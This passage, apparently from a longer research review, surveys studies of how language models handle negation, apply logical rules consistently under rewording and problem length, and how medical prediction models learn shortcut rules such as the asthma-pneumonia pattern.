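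The examples are good evidence that construction occurs, but the percentages are weaker evidence that it dominates. The search could look for a match among up to 90 words per example. It also covered only negated prompts, so we can't tell how often "solid" would turn up when the prompt simply asks for a gas. The standard for a match was also loose. A worked example in the search instructions accepted "commercial" as evidence of "not biodegradable" because it could be related to "unnatural".

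Later feedforward layers turn the constructed representation into an answer. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, the researchers found a feature in one such layer that promotes "Windows" and ".exe". They found readable features like this one for eight of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected.

### Repeating the same answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, ran a larger test that included two recent commercial models. They took questions from six existing datasets covering facts, reasoning over documents, and images, and negated each with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city except Madrid is a correct answer. After removing faulty questions, they had 105,048 examples.

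For questions that a model had answered correctly without negation, the researchers checked whether its answer changed when they added it.

| Model | Correct without negation | Answer changes under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
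| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, the reverse of what Jang and colleagues had found.

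The models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied by model. A system that applied the rule "name a city other than the capital" would not show this pattern, since being sure of the capital makes it easier to avoid.

Each model also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. A model that tends to answer "Paris" will usually be right when asked which city is not the capital of a given country, but it will be wrong when the country is France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset that Yoon and colleagues examined, the model changed its answer less often when the original answer was also one it tended to give to negated questions.

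### A shared direction for negation

Yoon and colleagues studied the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3 12B, using cases where the model had changed its answer appropriately. Activation patching showed that information about "not" first reaches the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and then moves to the end of the prompt in the middle layers.

At that final position, negation changes the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. The individual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean, where 1 would mean identical directions. When the researchers subtracted this mean change from the activations of a negated prompt, the model gave the original answer again in up to 48.6% of cases. The shared direction therefore seems to indicate that the prompt is negated without specifying an alternative answer, which later layers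 have to supply.

Those later layers change in three ways:

- Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Others attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain feedforward neurons promote favourite cities.

When Yoon and colleagues set five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to the values they would have had without negation, the original answer returned in 56.3% of cases.

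The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. In one important head, negation cut attention to words like "Spain" to 8.6% when the model succeeded (it had been 36.3%), but only to 17.2% when the model failed (it had been 38.1%). Doubling the change that negation causes in the 256 neurons fixed about 41% of failures. Yoon and colleagues conclude that negation fails when suppression is too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer.

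The researchers did not fully establish this explanation. If strong retrieval of the original answer caused the failures, the heads that retrieve it should contribute more when the model fails. They measured this contribution in four models and did not find it to be larger in failures. In Gemma 3 4B, it was clearly smaller.

The shared direction also matters less in some models than in others. In the main comparison, subtracting it increased the share of cases with the original answer from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3 12B, and from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama 3.1-8B it made no difference (19.6% and 19.7%). But the layer used for Llama was not the best one. In a separate test on factual questions, subtracting the direction at an earlier layer moved Llama's preference about a fifth of the way back towards the original answer.

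### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method called ALiT (Adaptive Logit Inversion Training). It takes the change that negation already makes to the model's scores and exaggerates it until another answer wins by a set margin. The target scores are

original scores + β · (negated scores − original scores),

where β is at least 1. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the larger the margin has to be.

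For example, suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 on the original question. On the negated question, "Madrid" falls to 8 and "Paris" rises to 7, but "Madrid" still scores higher. ALiT multiplies these changes by β, which makes the target scores 10 − 2β for "Madrid" and 6 + β for "Paris". It uses the smallest β that puts "Paris" ahead by 4, Madrid's original lead. This gives β = 8/3 and targets of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". A second part of the training keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions from changing.

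The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the six datasets. On new questions from that dataset, the rate at which answers changed rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On the other five, it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The model's average score on four general tests hardly fell, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Other training methods changed as many answers but had side effects. Training directly on examples of acceptable answers made the model rely on a few stock replies. Two methods that penalised the original answer often produced replies of the wrong kind.

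ALiT did not solve the favourite-answer problem. Yoon and colleagues report that when the original answer was also the model's favourite, ALiT raised the rate at which answers changed only from 34.2% to 40.2%, compared with a rise from 53.2% to 67.1% in all other cases. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%, because an overall rate should lie between the rates for its two groups. Yoon and colleagues may have averaged the results differently, but the size of the improvement is uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

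### Comparing the two accounts

The two groups agree that these models respond to "not" internally but often still give the wrong answer. They disagree about which mechanism matters most and why it fails.

Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts. "Not a gas" excludes a whole class and has natural opposites that a model can represent, such as "solid", whereas "not the capital of Spain" excludes a single city and has no opposite, so a model has less to construct. The models also differed. Zhou and colleagues studied models trained only to predict text, while Yoon and colleagues studied models trained further to follow instructions. Both groups examined a version of Llama 3.1-8B, but Yoon and colleagues based their account mainly on Gemma.

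The interventions also test different things. Zhou and colleagues ablated attention in the middle layers, which showed where the model needs information about negation, but not whether that information promotes one answer or suppresses another. They used the logit lens to judge that, but it does not test causes. Yoon and colleagues measured the probabilities of both answers after each intervention. Undoing negation's effect on five heads made the original answer about 31 times as likely on average and the alternative about a tenth as likely, so those heads help both to suppress the original answer and to promote the alternative. Doubling negation's effect on the neurons made the original answer far less likely and the alternative slightly less likely too, so that intervention worked by suppression.

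Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to shortcut heads that override a working negation mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a mechanism that is itself too weak. If Zhou and colleagues are right, removing the heads that retrieve the familiar answer should fix many failures. Yoon and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 3 12B. They removed what five such heads had taken from words like "Spain", and this fixed only about 5% of failures. The result favours their account for the questions they tested, but it does not rule out shortcut heads as the cause, because Zhou and colleagues ablated far more heads.

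*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of where GPT-2 small, an older model, processes negation, but not of how well. Using 12,000 sentence pairs, the study traced negation mainly to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Its score counts a failure when negation makes a word less likely. But "France" should become less likely when "Paris is the capital of" becomes "Paris is not the capital of", so the reported 100% failure rate for capitals means that GPT-2 always shifted in the sensible direction. Disabling the heads also had opposite effects on the study's own sentences and on an outside dataset, where the effect was tiny.

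Yoon and colleagues also contrast their models with people, who on some accounts use the original meaning to work out what to exclude. The evidence on people comes from other tasks, so it does not tell us how they would answer Yoon and colleagues' questions. For example, in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) studied phrases with negated adjectives. According to a summary by Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), people first interpret such an adjective as affirmative, then shift towards the opposite meaning without fully reaching it.

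### Might the models be correcting a slip?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost any city would be a correct answer. A helpful listener might assume that "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, mostly using a language model, but they told it not to reject questions merely for being unusual in conversation. Their dataset may therefore contain many questions that look like mistakes.

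Jang and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that large models treat a negation word as a grammatical error. The link with confidence doesn't settle whether they do, because a model that is confident in the ordinary answer may also be more likely to treat an odd question as a mistake. The success of ALiT doesn't settle it either, because ALiT may simply have taught the model to take odd questions literally.

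One way to test the objection is to use an instruction that nobody could mistake for a slip. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and added "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer", or whichever word was obvious. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to choose that word anyway, and in 44% when it had been very likely to. If P is the word's probability without the instruction, the fitted chance of a violation is

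1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P)),

which rises from about 5% at P = 0 to about 45% at P = 1. Models can therefore fail at negation when the wording is clear, and confidence makes this worse. But Rana's prompts also create a conflict, since the forbidden word is usually the only good answer. Some violations may reflect how the model resolved that conflict.

Rana's measurements don't match the shortcut account. In the last three layers, attention pushed against the forbidden word, and the feedforward layers pushed towards it. In failures, attention pushed less and the feedforward layers pushed more. The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, which suggests that naming a word can prompt the model to use it.

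Researchers can also avoid odd questions by asking models whether they agree with statements about what someone should do. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store", which amounts to approving of robbery. But they agreed with the versions without "NOT" only 29% of the time. A model that ignored "NOT" would give similar answers to both versions, but so would one that tended to disagree with any statement. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses a measure that separates ignoring a negation from the opposite tendency, agreeing too readily with whatever the prompt proposes.

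*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not".

The strongest models do very well when the prompt states exactly what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested this with sets of rules in which "not" can have several meanings. Suppose one rule is "Alice is on duty if Bob is not" and another is "Bob is on duty if Alice is not". One of them is on duty, but the rules don't settle which. "Alice is on duty" is true if it only has to hold in one consistent possibility, false if it has to hold in every possibility, and undetermined under a third standard. Each prompt named the standard to apply. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right on all 120 sets of rules under all four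 standards tested. Three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the standard. All the sets were of a similar size, so the perfect scores may not extend to larger ones.

Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes with the invented rules, but repeated its original answer in about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' cases. This difference is consistent with the idea that the model was correcting apparent slips. It is equally consistent with the shortcut account, because invented rules have no familiar answer that the model could give instead of the correct one. Repeating Yoon and colleagues' test with a sentence explaining that the "not" is intentional would help to distinguish the two explanations.

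## Whether language models apply rules consistently when problems are rewritten

Researchers test whether a model follows a rule by rewriting problems in ways that should not change the correct answer. They keep a problem's logical form and change its length, the names, the wording, the order of the statements or the plausibility of the conclusion. If the model's answer changes, the model is not reliable over that range of inputs.

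The simplest examples are syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The table shows a valid form and an invalid one, with examples adapted from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025).

| Conclusion | Valid: all A are B, all C are A, so all C are B | Invalid: all A are B, all C are B, so all C are A |
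|---|---|---|
| Believable | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. |
| Unbelievable | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |
| Nonsense | All blargs are zimons. All glorps are blargs. So all glorps are zimons. | All blargs are zimons. All glorps are zimons. So all glorps are blargs. |

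A model that follows the rule gives the same answer for every argument in a column. It accepts the argument about whales, because whales would walk if all mammals did. It rejects the one about roses, because the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that mice are flowers. A model that relies on plausibility gets the arguments about robins and mice right but those about whales and roses wrong, and it has no basis for judging the nonsense versions.

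### Plausible conclusions

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, as Evans, Barston and Pollard described in 1983. Psychologists call this a content effect, and several studies had found it in language models by 2024. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured it with 1,280 syllogisms built from related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. These are the accuracies of two of their models:

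| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, after written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, a plausible conclusion raised its accuracy on valid arguments by 39 points and lowered it on invalid ones by 31. The content effect, measured as the average of these two gaps, was 35 points. Written reasoning reduced the effect to about 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 points to under 2 in Qwen3-14B.

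Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of the content effect. To get a validity direction, they took the average activation for arguments that a model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from statements that the model called true or false. The two directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two unrelated concepts. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations often reversed a model's judgement of validity. They suspect that the two became linked because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, which would make plausibility a shortcut for validity. The similarity between the directions is unlikely to fully explain the content effect, because written reasoning reduced the effect without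 making the directions less similar.

Plausibility barely affects stronger models' accuracy on simple syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99.6% of the time, and three other models scored at least 99%. These four models' accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between syllogisms where logic and plausibility agreed and those where they conflicted.

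Among the weakest models, the gap was as large as 47 points, for Llama 3.2 3B, but that figure is misleading. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the syllogisms where logic and plausibility agreed were invalid, and most of those where they conflicted were valid. By the study's totals, a model that always answered "invalid" would be right on 64 of 82 in the first group and 20 of 78 in the second, a gap of 52 points with no influence from plausibility. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so most of its gap may come from a tendency to answer "invalid". The measure used by Bertolazzi and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones.

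### Equivalent wording

"If it rains, the ground gets wet" is equivalent to its *contrapositive*, "If the ground does not get wet, it is not raining." For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four variants of each, using contrapositives, double negation, passive voice and other changes. One kind of variant reversed the correct answer, and the rest preserved it.

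A model has five chances to make a mistake across the five versions, so the share of problems it gets right in all five should be lower than its accuracy on single questions. The last column below shows what that share would be if every version were as easy as the original and the model's mistakes were independent.

| Model | Original right | All five right | All five right, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
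| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 60.3% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 98.9% | 86.6% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93% |

The two GPT-5.4 models with reasoning off were the only ones that did worse than this calculation predicts, so they are the only ones for which these totals show that rewriting made the questions harder. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the variant correctly for 98.7% of passive sentences, 84.6% of double negations and 72.4% of contrapositives. It therefore had trouble with logical changes, not with rewording in general. However, the contrapositive category is loose. For a question about whether cats are mammals, it includes "If someone claimed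 cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?"

Failures are more common in problems with several steps. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, rewrote the rules in such problems using standard logical equivalences. For example, "If Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" can become "Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club." When they mixed three kinds of rewriting, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21% to 38% of problems. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower when the original problems were run twice, so randomness explains little of this. Listing the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

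Liu and colleagues argue that the models failed to recognise equivalent problems, and not that the rewritten problems were harder. Between two rewritten sets, o3's answers changed from right to wrong in 12.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 10.8%. But the gap between those figures is the difference in o3's accuracy on the two sets, so it shows only that the sets were about equally hard for o3. Both may have been harder than the originals. Either way, the models were not reliable across equivalent wordings.

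Changing names seems to matter less. In a pilot with 30 problems, *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced all the symbols with invented words such as "Blorp". GPT-5.2 then solved 22 problems, up from 20, and Gemini 3 solved 10, down from 12. A pilot this small could have detected only a large effect.

In 2024 Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often could not supply A when asked about B, a failure known as the *reversal curse*. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training a model to predict the next word in "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but does not directly make A more likely after B. Training a model to fill in hidden words can help, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if A is among the words the model has to predict.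 Even then, the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries. These results concern recall of facts learned in training, so they do not show that a model would fail to reverse a statement it can see in its prompt.

### Longer problems

A rule for putting things in order works the same way for four people as for a thousand. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested models on descriptions of lines of 4 to 1,024 people. Each description gave statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in random order, and the model was asked whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. A second version reworded some of the statements without changing their meaning, as in "Bob is behind Amy".

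When answering immediately, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 98.3% with four people and 73.1% with 1,024. The share of problems it got right in both versions fell further, from 97.0% to 56.8%. This task has a shortcut, because the person at the front appears in only one statement, and that statement shows which end of the line they are at. A model could therefore fail because it doesn't find that statement among a thousand, rather than because the chain of reasoning is long.

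Accuracy also changed with the wording, even when the same ordering rule applied. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half the questions. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that requires longer chains of inference. A model reads a list of conditions, each joining two statements with OR, and decides whether all of them can be true together. "If A then B" counts as such a condition, since it means "not A, or B". Take the four conditions "if A then B", "if B then not A", "if not A then C" and "if C then A". The first two rule out A being true and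 the last two rule out A being false, so the four cannot all hold. Lengthening this chain of conditions makes the contradiction harder to find without changing the rule.

On contradictory lists, Qwen3-Next's accuracy fell from 100% with 5 conditions to 76.7% with 100, and GPT-OSS's fell from 91.7% to 40.0%. A correct answer also did not prove that the reasoning was correct. On one set of lists with ten conditions that could all be true together, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model always answered correctly, but it produced values that satisfied the conditions only 1.7% of the time. It also classified every contradictory list with five conditions as possible to satisfy, so it seems to have had a strong tendency to answer "yes".

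### Immediate answers, written reasoning and reinforcement training

Many of these failures occur when a model has to answer immediately, without the extra computation that written steps allow. But telling a model to think step by step does not always help. In Gu and Chen's tests, that instruction raised GPT-5.4-mini's score for getting all five versions right by only 1.4 points and did not change GPT-5.4's. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning often had the same bias towards plausible conclusions as immediate answers, with the steps used to justify the plausible answer.

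Many models have also learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. This built-in reasoning had a much larger effect than the instruction. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort on lines of up to 1,024 people.

| Reasoning effort | Original right | Rewritten version right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
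| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort solved 94.0% of the original problems but 65.0% of the rewritten versions. The problems in this test were also presented differently, so the extra length may not be the reason for the drop in accuracy.

More reasoning can also make results worse. At high effort, the share of questions about "all" and "some" for which GPT-5.4 got all five versions right fell from 92% to 20%, though on stacked negations it rose from 50% to 94%. On the "all" and "some" questions, the model now answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250 questions, and Gu and Chen marked all of these answers wrong. They describe the model as overcautious. But in modern logic, "All A are B" does not imply "Some A are B", because there may be no A. Bertolazzi and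 colleagues state that their syllogisms assume at least one A exists. If some of Gu and Chen's questions depend on the same assumption, GPT-5.4 may instead have been applying a stricter rule than they intended.

Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer about an ordering and adding a bonus when its answers agreed across four versions of the same problem. The training problems left out all words for positions in a line. In the better of two training runs, accuracy on "in front of" and "behind" still rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, and the share of problems where the model gave both versions the same answer rose from 57.3% to 73.3%. Ordinary training on worked answers had produced perfect scores on the relations it covered, but almost no improvement on "in front of" and "behind". The model trained with reinforcement learning still failed on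 long lines. With 256 people or more, its answers to the two versions agreed less often than they would have by chance, given its proportion of "yes" answers.

This is good evidence that a network can learn a rule well enough to apply it to new words. It is weaker evidence about rules that networks learn unprompted, because training rewarded the same accuracy and consistency that the test measured. Results from commercial reasoning models have the same limitation, since their training also rewards correct answers to logic and mathematics problems. Turning reasoning off does not undo this training, so GPT-5.4's immediate answers do not show what next-word prediction alone would have produced. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement training. How the model came to follow the rule does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether it is reliable.

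### Failures that may come from the test

The best-known dispute concerns GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 existing problems and wrote 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of these models and accounted for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which can make the arithmetic harder without changing the logic, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of those eight models. The other 12 models may still have been affected, since 100 original problems may be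 too few to detect a small drop.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles became complex enough. In one puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the test had marked models as failing on cases with no correct answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The original researchers replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a good reply for this puzzle, because the unsolvable cases cannot explain failures on solvable ones.

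The comment also discusses how small errors add up in long answers. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999, the chance of 10,000 correct tokens in a row is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. With a probability of 0.999, the chance falls below 0.005%. This assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes, but many models do. Even so, a model that has learned something close to the rule, and applies it almost perfectly at each step, can be unreliable on long problems.

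Limits on reasoning length create a similar ambiguity. Jiang and Zhai allowed Qwen3.5-27B 24,000 tokens of reasoning. At least 99.6% of the answers it finished were right. When they counted unfinished answers as wrong, accuracy was 87.0% on the original problems and 79.1% on the rewritten versions.

Some rewritten questions are ambiguous. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports only 29.2% accuracy on questions beginning "Does it not follow that…?", where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell most for some of the strongest models, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each losing at least 60 points. In ordinary English, "Does it not follow?" usually means "Surely it follows?", so a model that reads it this way will answer "yes" when the conclusion follows and be marked wrong. A score far below chance is better explained by this consistent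 reading than by confusion.

### Comparison with people

A language model that makes the same mistakes as people might be a good model of human thought even if it reasons poorly. Loo and colleagues tested this by comparing language models with people who had learned the same invented adjectives, such as "wudsy". Of the rules defining these adjectives, 34 were built from AND, OR, NOT and XOR, and 78 involved other objects in the set, such as "same colour as another object". For these 78 rules, GPT-4 was right on 73.7% of the last quarter of objects, and people on 79.2%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to state the rules, it did not give a correct final version of any of the 78. It usually combined features of the objects it had seen, such as "large circle or medium triangle".

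The researchers then trained Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model, to predict how people would label the objects. On new lists of objects, its predictions explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best earlier model, which had logical operators built in. When they trained the model on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate but matched people less closely, explaining only 57.6% of the variation in their answers.

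The resemblance extended to some new rules. Leaving 20 of the 112 rules out of the training did not significantly change how well Gemma-7B predicted people's answers on them. But on two rules about majorities and minorities, a concept absent from all 112, the model behaved almost exactly as it had before training. This fits the suggestion by Loo and colleagues that a network may learn operators that work only over a limited domain.

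Human content effects are therefore relevant to whether networks reason as people do, but a wrong answer is no safer to use when people make the same mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues' test and a comparison with people can both be fair, as long as nobody treats a human-like score as evidence of reliability.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Some language models fail some of these tests, but the same technology has also solved famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The company's system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Scott Aaronson writes in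 *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have also gone through and understood it.

Lean is an ordinary program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps under fixed rules. If Lean certifies a proof, the theorem, as written in Lean's language, follows from the stated assumptions, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the conjecture people had in mind, so experts still have to compare the two.

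The certificate also covers only the finished proof, not the network's other steps or its next proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of an error that models still make in formal proofs. The rule *modus tollens* says that from "if p then q" and "not q", you can conclude "not p". In the version tested, the rule also covers "if p then not q" together with "q", because it only requires that one statement be the negation of the other. Every model tested got this wrong at some point.

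When a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step, a network can make errors and still produce a correct proof. If the checker rejects a step, the network can try another, so it can complete a proof of 10,000 steps without getting every step right the first time. Finding the proof still takes great ability, because Lean does not suggest which steps to try. When a model reasons in ordinary language about a contract or a patient, no program checks each step, so the reliability of the conclusion depends on the model's own reasoning.

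## Learned rules in medicine

The best-known unwanted rule that models have learned from patient records is that asthma protects people with pneumonia. Researchers discovered it in the mid-1990s while trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

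Neural networks made the best predictions. The researchers scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (random guessing scores 0.5). On one dataset, a network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature of a patient a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.77. On a second dataset, the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

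The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

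The rule appeared in the rule-based system and in logistic regression, where asthma had a negative weight. Caruana and colleagues only inferred that the neural network had learned it. They reason that if the rule-based system had learned the rule, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", but in slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) says only "probably". The inference is plausible, since the network learned from the same records and fitted them better. They could have tested it directly by adding asthma to some patients' records and checking whether the predicted risk fell.

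The researchers could have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what other similar rules it contained. If pregnant patients had also received extra care, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could see the weight on asthma and correct it by hand.

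In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features. They used a newer kind of model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so people can inspect and edit every curve. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again learned the asthma rule. It also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, died less often because they received earlier or more intensive care.

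Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients received the same care. The invented hospital alarm failed on a combination of conditions missing from its training data. The asthma rule could fail even on patients exactly like those in the records, because using the model to decide on admission would change their care. Caruana (2022) points out that the same model is fine for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

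### Images from different hospitals

Some chest X-ray models for COVID-19 relied on features of the image that revealed which hospital or scanner it came from. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one hospital and 1,000 X-rays of other patients from a second, and each hospital prints its own marker in the corner. A network can label every image correctly from the marker alone, and it will do equally well on new images from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, where every X-ray has the same marker, it would give every patient the same answer.

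*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a systematic review of 62 published AI models for COVID-19 that found none fit for clinical use. The main reasons were mismatches between training and test data and a lack of testing on new patients as they arrived. These findings don't show how many of the 62 models used a shortcut, because a model can fail at a new hospital for other reasons.

In *EndoGov*, Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to sort patients with endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb) into four risk groups, using tissue images, molecular data or both. The networks' accuracy fell from 78–90% on the original collection of patients to 21–31% on 95 patients from another collection. Answering "low" every time would have scored 54% on the second collection, since 51 of those 95 patients were low-risk.

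Dai and colleagues think that differences in tissue processing, scanners and laboratory tests explain the drop, but they did not test these causes separately. They also did not try to adapt the networks to the new data, and they describe the comparison as a stress test.

### Removing the right answer

Researchers can also test medical models by changing the answer options in exam questions without changing the medical problem. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 100 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. Six models were told to reason step by step and answered both versions.

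| Model | Original questions right | Altered questions right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
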